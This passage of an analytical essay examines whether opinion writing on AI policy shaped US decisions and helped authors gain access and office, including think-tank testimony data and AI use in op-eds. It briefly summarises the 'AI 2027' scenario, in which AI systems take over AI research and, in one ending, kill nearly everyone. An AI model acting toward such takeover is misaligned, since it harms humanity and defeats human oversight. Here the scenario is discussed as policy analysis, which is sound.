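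The remedies do match, and the match came after the September essay, but this does not prove that the essay had any influence. The statement about the Accord is Amodei's own, and authors tend to notice resemblances to their own proposals. He does not say that the White House took the idea from him. If it did, it is at least as likely to have heard the idea in a meeting with Anthropic as to have read it in an essay on his website. The drafters of the SAFE AI Act chose government employees where Amodei had suggested independent groups such as METR, so they either changed his idea or found theirs elsewhere.

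Amodei used his essay to commit Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and no editor or official had to agree. An ordinary op-ed writer could not do this. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay the same day, but Altman had been talking to officials about slowing down since July. A few hours before the essay appeared, Bloomberg had reported that Altman told employees the same thing, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). The endorsement is good evidence that Altman agreed with Amodei, but not that the essay changed his mind.

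Critics disputed Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Barrett thought a chief executive who wanted a slower pace should slow down his own company. These objections would have given a legislator grounds to ignore the essay, though they do not bear directly on whether it had an effect. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and said the United States had to beat China.

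The op-eds may still have affected what people concluded from the break-in. It could as easily have led to calls for prosecuting OpenAI or spending more on cybersecurity, but the op-eds gave readers other specific measures to ask for, namely a ban, an accident investigator or an embedded evaluator. If there is evidence that this led any legislator to prefer one bill over another, it would probably come from interviews with the staff who drafted the bills.

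### Vance and "AI 2027"

Interviews sometimes provide an answer to the second test. On April 3, 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a long scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and the United States and China race towards superintelligence. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. In May, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance about AI. Vance said he had read the paper by an earlier guest of Douthat's, referring to Kokotajlo.

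Writers rarely get such clear evidence that someone in high office read their work. "AI 2027" was published on a website and not as an op-ed, but it shows that even a documented reading may not have the intended effect. When Douthat asked whether the American government would be able to pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. "AI 2027" tried to show how dangerous a race would be, but a reader who already feared China could take it as a new reason to race.

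Two months later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose main theme was winning the race. The plan did recommend research on understanding and controlling AI systems, in line with the concerns of "AI 2027". But researchers had been asking for funding for that work for years, and Vance is not known to have put it in the plan. The administration's enthusiasm for the race also predates the scenario. In Paris in February 2025, Vance had told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

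Each row of the table below pairs an article or group of articles with a decision that someone might credit to it. "Partly" means that the evidence points to the article as a cause but has another reasonable explanation.

| Article and possible effect | Came first? | Known reader? | Wording or remedy reappears? | Rival causes too weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME, and the White House briefing question | Yes | Yes, the reporter | Yes, a quotation | Yes |
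| Yudkowsky in TIME, and Biden's 2023 order | Partly; work on AI policy had begun | The press secretary heard a quotation | No | No |
| Amodei's 2025 op-ed, and the 99 to 1 vote | Before the vote, but after the opposition formed | None known | Partly; the ban went, but no standard replaced it | No |
| Ball and Buchanan in the Times, and the 2026 order | No; the plan was under discussion | None known | Mostly no | No |
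| Ball and Frazier in Lawfare, and the 2026 order | No, but before the final changes | None known | Yes, but the remedy is common | No |
| September 2026 op-eds, and the bills in Congress | Partly; Lieu's proposal came earlier | None known | Partly | No |
| Amodei's September 2026 essay, and embedded evaluators in the Accord and the SAFE AI Act | Yes, as far as the dates show | Rival executives, but no known drafter | Yes, with changes | No |
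| "AI 2027", and the 2025 Action Plan | Partly; the race policy is older | Yes, the vice president | Mostly no | No |

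## Does publication bring authors standing, access and office?

If articles build standing and access, their authors should later become witnesses, advisers or officials. Congress publishes the names of its witnesses, so researchers can study testimony, but other kinds of access are harder to count. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a report on think tank funding from the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, notes that scholars at these organizations write questions for congressional hearings and help draft bills, largely out of public view.

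### Press mentions and testimony

A few organisations get much of the press attention. In a study published in 2000, Andrew Rich and Kent Weaver counted how often six national newspapers mentioned 51 American think tanks in news stories and on op-ed pages. According to *Wonk If You Love Policy*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study, Brookings, Heritage and the American Enterprise Institute together got at least a third of the mentions in five of the six papers. Washington-based think tanks got from 69 percent of the mentions in The New York Times to 86 percent in USA Today. Think tanks working on state policy, the fastest-growing type, got less than two percent in five of the papers. Rich and Weaver thought money explained part of the difference. Heritage's 1996 budget was $24.2 million, eleven times that of the liberal Worldwatch Institute.

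Prominence on the opinion pages may not mean that officials value an organisation's advice. Rich (2001), in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress and the News Media*, examined the testimony and newspaper mentions of 66 think tanks between 1991 and 1995. When congressional staff and journalists wanted guidance on an issue, they slightly preferred credible organisations with no obvious ideology. To build support for an idea, in staged hearings or on editorial pages, they relied more on ideological organisations, which put more effort into marketing. A think tank could therefore publish many op-eds and testify often before Congress simply because the committee chairs already agreed with it.

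In the doctoral thesis *Predators and Principles*, Bland (2020) counted testimony and newspaper mentions for 35 think tanks during the Congress that sat from January 2017 to January 2019. People from these think tanks testified 321 times, and three newspapers mentioned the organisations 431 times. A mention could be a quotation, a reference to research or an article by someone at the think tank, so op-eds were only part of the total. Donald Abelson had counted testimony in much the same way, including in work on the Iraq war.

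| Measure | Correlation with testimony |
|---|---|
| Mentions in The Wall Street Journal | 0.75 |
| Mentions in all three newspapers | 0.74 |
| Posts on Twitter per month | 0.67 |
| Mentions in The New York Times | 0.66 |
| Mentions in The Washington Post | 0.63 |
| Budget over two years | 0.47 |
| Age of the think tank | 0.24 |
| Being based in Washington | 0.10 |

The correlation of 0.74 between press mentions and testimony means that differences in press mentions account, statistically, for about 55 percent (0.74 squared) of the differences in testimony. Bland also combined Twitter posts, Twitter followers and Wall Street Journal mentions in one model, which accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in testimony. In that model, each extra mention in the Journal came with about 1.1 extra appearances before Congress.

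Bland left budgets out of the model, which raises the suspicion that rich think tanks simply get more of everything. The published correlations allow a rough check. Budgets had a correlation of 0.29 with press mentions and 0.47 with testimony. A partial correlation estimates how closely press mentions and testimony would be related among think tanks with equal budgets:

(0.74 − 0.29 × 0.47) ÷ √((1 − 0.29²) × (1 − 0.47²)) ≈ 0.71

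This is approximate, since Bland had budget figures for fewer think tanks, but it suggests that money explains little of the link.

A bigger problem is that Bland measured mentions and testimony over the same two years, which makes the direction of cause unclear. A committee might invite a researcher whose article it had noticed, or a reporter might quote a researcher who had just testified. Interest in Iran might also lead both Congress and the newspapers to call the think tank with the best-known Iran specialist. In addition, three organisations (Heritage, the American Enterprise Institute and the Center for Strategic and International Studies) supplied 35 percent of the testimony, and a few large cases can strongly affect a correlation. The thesis also compared organisations rather than authors, and a junior researcher at Heritage does not necessarily share its standing.

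Party control may also explain who gets invited. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations among about two million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Congressional committees drew more on left-leaning think tanks when Democrats controlled the chamber and more on right-leaning ones when Republicans did. A think tank could therefore gain a lot of access after an election without changing what it published.

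The same study gives some reason to prefer reports to op-eds. When government bodies cited documents that cited scientific research, more of those documents came from think tanks than from other parts of government. Think tanks that used more science in their reports also received more citations from other think tanks, whatever their ideology. Kim and colleagues did not compare reports with newspaper articles, but a 700-word op-ed has little room for scientific evidence.

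### From an essay to an office

The best-known article that led to high office is probably Jeane Kirkpatrick's "Dictatorships and Double Standards", published in the magazine Commentary in November 1979. Kirkpatrick, a Georgetown University professor, criticised President Carter for helping to bring down friendly autocrats in Iran and Nicaragua. Richard Allen, a foreign policy adviser to Ronald Reagan, gave Reagan the essay. Reagan admired it, contacted Kirkpatrick and brought her into his presidential campaign. In early 1981 she became his ambassador to the United Nations.

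This case does well on the tests for telling a cause from a coincidence. The essay came first, Reagan certainly read it, and Kirkpatrick was a Democrat, so his staff would have been less likely to find her through the Republican Party. She already worked at the American Enterprise Institute, where Reagan's team had plenty of contacts, so she might have got a post without the essay, but it is less likely that she would have got the one she did.

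Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times in April 2023. In June the British government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce. The government had announced the taskforce in March, so the essay can't have prompted its creation. The essay may well have helped Hogarth get the job, since it appeared while the government needed a chair. But he had also invested in dozens of AI companies and had co-written a widely read annual report on AI since 2018, so officials looking for someone who knew the technology and the people running the companies could have found him without the essay.

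Dean Ball wrote Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, while working at the Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets. In April 2025 he joined the White House as an adviser, and he helped write the AI Action Plan before leaving that August. Officials could see from more than a year of his posts how he reasoned about one bill after another, and that he shared their scepticism of state regulation. The newsletter couldn't have helped him in the way a byline in a selective magazine might, because no outside editor had vouched for it. Ball had also worked at several think tanks, and he might instead have reached the White House through people he knew.

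Ball's newsletter may have helped him into office, and having held office then helped him publish in The New York Times. When the Times ran his essay with Ben Buchanan in May 2026, part of the essay's appeal was surely that the two had advised presidents of opposite parties.

People remember Kirkpatrick, Hogarth and Ball because they got posts. Many others published equally good essays and never heard from the government, but nobody keeps a list of them.

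There are also more direct routes into government than publishing. E. J. Fagan says in the interview with Grossmann that partisan think tanks are probably the most important source of ideological staff for the executive branch. Heritage used to keep a directory of conservative policy experts, which it placed in university libraries. Other organisations pay for people to work in government. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had funded fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices. Politico described the institute as effectively the creation of Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. A fellow in a Senate office can help write a question or a clause without having published anything.

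### Authors who had access first

Jake Sullivan set out American policy on chips more than three years before he wrote about AI in Foreign Affairs, so the essay cannot explain his access to anyone in the Biden administration. On September 16, 2022, while he was Biden's national security adviser, he told an audience at a Washington think tank that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the administration had already told Nvidia privately about new restrictions on two of its best chips. Broader export controls followed in October. Colin Kahl's essays on the AI race cannot explain his access to the administration either, because he wrote them in 2025 and 2026, after leaving the Pentagon in 2023.

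Buchanan's case is less clear. Before he joined the White House in 2021, he was an academic at Georgetown who had written books about hacking and international politics. His early writing might have brought him into government, but a study that started with his Foreign Affairs essay would miss this because the essay came afterwards.

Former officials may also write to stay in consideration for office. American parties regularly lose power, and their experts need somewhere to work until it returns. Tom Daschle led the Senate's Democrats before he lost his seat. He then spent about four years at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and wrote a book on health care that, according to Fagan, essentially laid out Obama's later reform. Obama nominated him as health secretary, but the nomination failed after criticism of his work for health-care companies. The book may have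 strengthened the case for giving him that job, but he was already well known in the party.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, shows how little a person with access may depend on articles. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post from 2025 in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell writes that there is an excellent case for calling Schmidt the most influential American foreign-policy thinker of the early 21st century. Farrell credits him with spreading four ideas in Washington:

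- Competition between the United States and China matters more than anything else.
- Artificial general intelligence is close.
- The country that gets there first will probably win.
- America's great advantage is its control over advanced chips.

Farrell attributes this influence to Schmidt's talks and to his leadership of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it and the president. Schmidt also wrote articles, but the commission gave him a staff, a mandate and an audience that had asked for his advice.

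Farrell's evidence for how officials thought came partly from informal conversations. The journalist Graham Webster later interviewed people from the Biden administration, who confirmed that some key officials believed AI was approaching a threshold that China must not reach first. The interviews show that officials held these ideas, but they don't show that the ideas came from Schmidt. Webster gave more weight to CSET, a Georgetown research centre that combined arguments about general intelligence with detailed studies of where China depended on foreign chip technology.

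Schmidt changed course in 2025. A few months after promoting artificial general intelligence in The Wall Street Journal, he and Selina Xu argued in The New York Times that Silicon Valley was too fixated on it and should pay more attention to using the AI it already had. The article did not end the interest he had helped to build, and by the autumn of 2026 several members of Congress were writing bills about superintelligence.

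### How to separate the byline from the author

A researcher could use editors' scores to compare narrowly accepted authors with narrowly rejected ones. Suppose a magazine's editors score every submission from one to ten and usually publish those that score seven or more. Authors who scored six and authors who scored seven should be about equally able and well connected, which the researcher could check by comparing their previous jobs. If those who scored seven later testified more often, met more officials and got more government posts, publication would be a likely reason.

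Researchers could find testimony in congressional records and jobs in staff directories. Meetings would be harder to track, though authors could report them in a survey. Rejected authors also tend to send their work elsewhere, so comparing them with accepted authors would measure the advantage of publishing in, say, Foreign Affairs rather than on a less selective website. That effect is smaller than the effect of publishing at all.

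The main obstacle is finding enough authors. If five percent of the rejected group testified within two years, and publication doubled that rate to ten percent, a study would need about 435 authors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No single magazine is likely to have that many borderline submissions on AI, so several outlets would have to pool their records over some years or study all policy subjects together. They could also choose at random between two equally good drafts.

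A cheaper experiment could follow Schiff and Schiff in emailing state legislators. Researchers who have published op-eds could request meetings and mention the op-ed in a random half of their emails. Comparing the number of meetings from each half would show whether mentioning an op-ed helps its author get a meeting. The experiment would miss officials who read an article unprompted and contact the author, as Reagan's campaign in effect did with Kirkpatrick.

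### What a byline depends on

An official who has never met an author learns something from a byline only if it was hard to get. Imagine that one in ten people who submit op-eds on chip exports really understands the subject. An editor accepts 30 percent of the experts' drafts and five percent of the others. The chance that a published author is an expert is then 40 percent:

0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.4

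That is four times the chance for someone picked at random from the submissions. But if software helps the others write convincing drafts, and the editor accepts 15 percent of those, the figure drops to 18 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an author's standing depends on how well editors can tell knowledge from fluency. An official also learns little about a former cabinet member from a byline, because the editor may have accepted the piece for the name.

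Guest authors have begun to write with AI. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 44,803 opinion articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Among articles these papers published between June and September 2025, it flagged 4.56 percent of opinion articles and 0.71 percent of news articles.

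| Newspaper | Opinion articles flagged | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| The New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% |

Most of these authors were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while veteran columnists had rates below half a percent. Opinion articles on science and technology, which would include most op-eds about AI, had the highest share of any subject in 2025, at nine percent.

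Detectors make mistakes, but probably not enough to explain these figures. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged three or four of the 3,420 from the summer of 2025, but it flagged about 156. A second detector agreed with Pangram on 78 percent of a sample of flagged news articles, so the true share may be somewhat lower. Two of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, which benefits if people think its product is needed.

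It is harder to say what the flagged authors did, because Pangram classed 86.5 percent of the flagged opinion articles as a mixture of human and AI writing and cannot tell whether an author asked for smoother sentences or for an argument. Politicians and chief executives have long put their names to articles that somebody else wrote. If software wrote the draft, that doesn't matter to an official who wants to know a senator's position, but it might matter a good deal to one looking for an adviser on chip exports, because the knowledge in the article may not be the author's.

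AI drafts can also contain more errors. Russell and colleagues checked 100 news articles that Pangram had labelled as wholly AI-generated and found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of them, compared with five of 100 articles labelled as human-written. The error rate is probably lower for flagged op-eds in the Times, where staff check facts and most flagged articles mix human and AI writing.

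Readers seldom find out when an author has used AI. In a sample of 200 flagged articles from 200 newspapers, seven authors disclosed using AI, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on it. Russell and colleagues recommend that opinion editors ask outside contributors to declare any AI use when they submit. Their data end in September 2025, and the tools have improved since, so the share of AI-assisted op-eds may well be higher now.

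### Who pays for the writing

A byline also loses value if readers suspect that someone paid for the conclusion. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to spend several months in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. Tani reported for Semafor that one of them wrote a story for NBC News in autumn 2025 about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits critical of it. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and was one of Tarbell's donors. OpenAI complained to NBC about the funding, and NBC then added a disclosure.

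Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a strict firewall separates its funding from its fellows' work and that the newsrooms decide what they cover. Coefficient Giving, another donor, said it had no involvement in coverage. Tani notes that fellows have written stories critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and discloses that Semafor itself briefly employed one. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view.

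The fellows are reporters, but the firewall argument applies equally to op-ed authors. In both cases, a donor that never interferes can still choose whom to fund. If it picks people who already worry about AI, every article may be sincere and independent while the articles as a group lean towards worry. The same goes for a company that pays a think tank whose researchers already oppose regulation. Disclosure lets readers see who was funded, but not which articles other people would have written with the same support.

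Each side of the argument over AI regulation accuses the other of hiding behind friendly organisations. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made this charge against groups that warn about AI. Critics of OpenAI point to Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry and has received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), denied giving money to any such committee, described Brockman's support as personal, and said that no outside political group speaks for it. The company also called on advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent.

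Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes this account, reporting that a campaign representative had named OpenAI as a corporate funder. Transformer belongs to Tarbell, so it has a stake in the disagreement. Futurism's *Open Secrets* accuses OpenAI of using a child-safety coalition as a front group. The article also reports that the company's lobbying spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, though registered lobbying is public.

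Some people may have paid both to get articles published and to get them read. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 people with followings on X who had probably been paid to share articles about AI. Most of the articles supported the industry or the administration's policy on chips, and only three took a cautious line on AI. Most of the posts did not mention payment. One political website's filing system labelled four of its five promoted articles "Sponsored". Another site launched in June, and every unsigned policy editorial it published in its first two months was part of a campaign.

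Model Republic inferred the payments from tracking codes in the links, which point to a marketing firm called Urban Legend. The firm declined to comment. The codes are good evidence that the firm organised the posts, but weaker evidence of who its clients were. Model Republic is also tied to the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies. If Model Republic's account is right, an aide who saw an article all over X might conclude that conservatives cared about it, when in fact a client had paid for the posts.

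Sponsors do not always determine what a think tank publishes. The conservative think tank American Compass opposed letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. Fox News' *China's rare earth dominance a 'national security threat,' strategist warns* reports that Qualcomm, a chip company that earns much of its revenue from Chinese customers, had helped pay for the group's anniversary gala in June 2025. The article presents this sponsorship as contradicting the group's position.

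Publishing can also damage an author's standing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a report on Nvidia posted to LessWrong that think-tank researchers who publish against the company's interests fear retaliation. He described rumours of attempted firings and hostile media stories, but found "no smoking gun". The fear may be exaggerated, but if it keeps some researchers quiet, published articles are a biased sample of what experts think, even when every author is honest.

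People who write about AI for a living often answer that the best-informed authors are bound to have ties to the companies, and that readers should judge the argument. This can work reasonably well. Buchanan's work for Anthropic was disclosed, so a reader of his Foreign Affairs essay could discount its call for more public support of AI companies and still check its estimate of how much electricity they need.

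Disclosure rules mostly cover direct ties like these. A paper that asks authors to declare conflicts of interest, as the Washington Examiner does, leaves them to decide what counts as one. A researcher might not think to mention that their employer has a donor who owns shares in an AI company. A form that authors fill in before publication also can't show that somebody will later pay 80 people to share the article.
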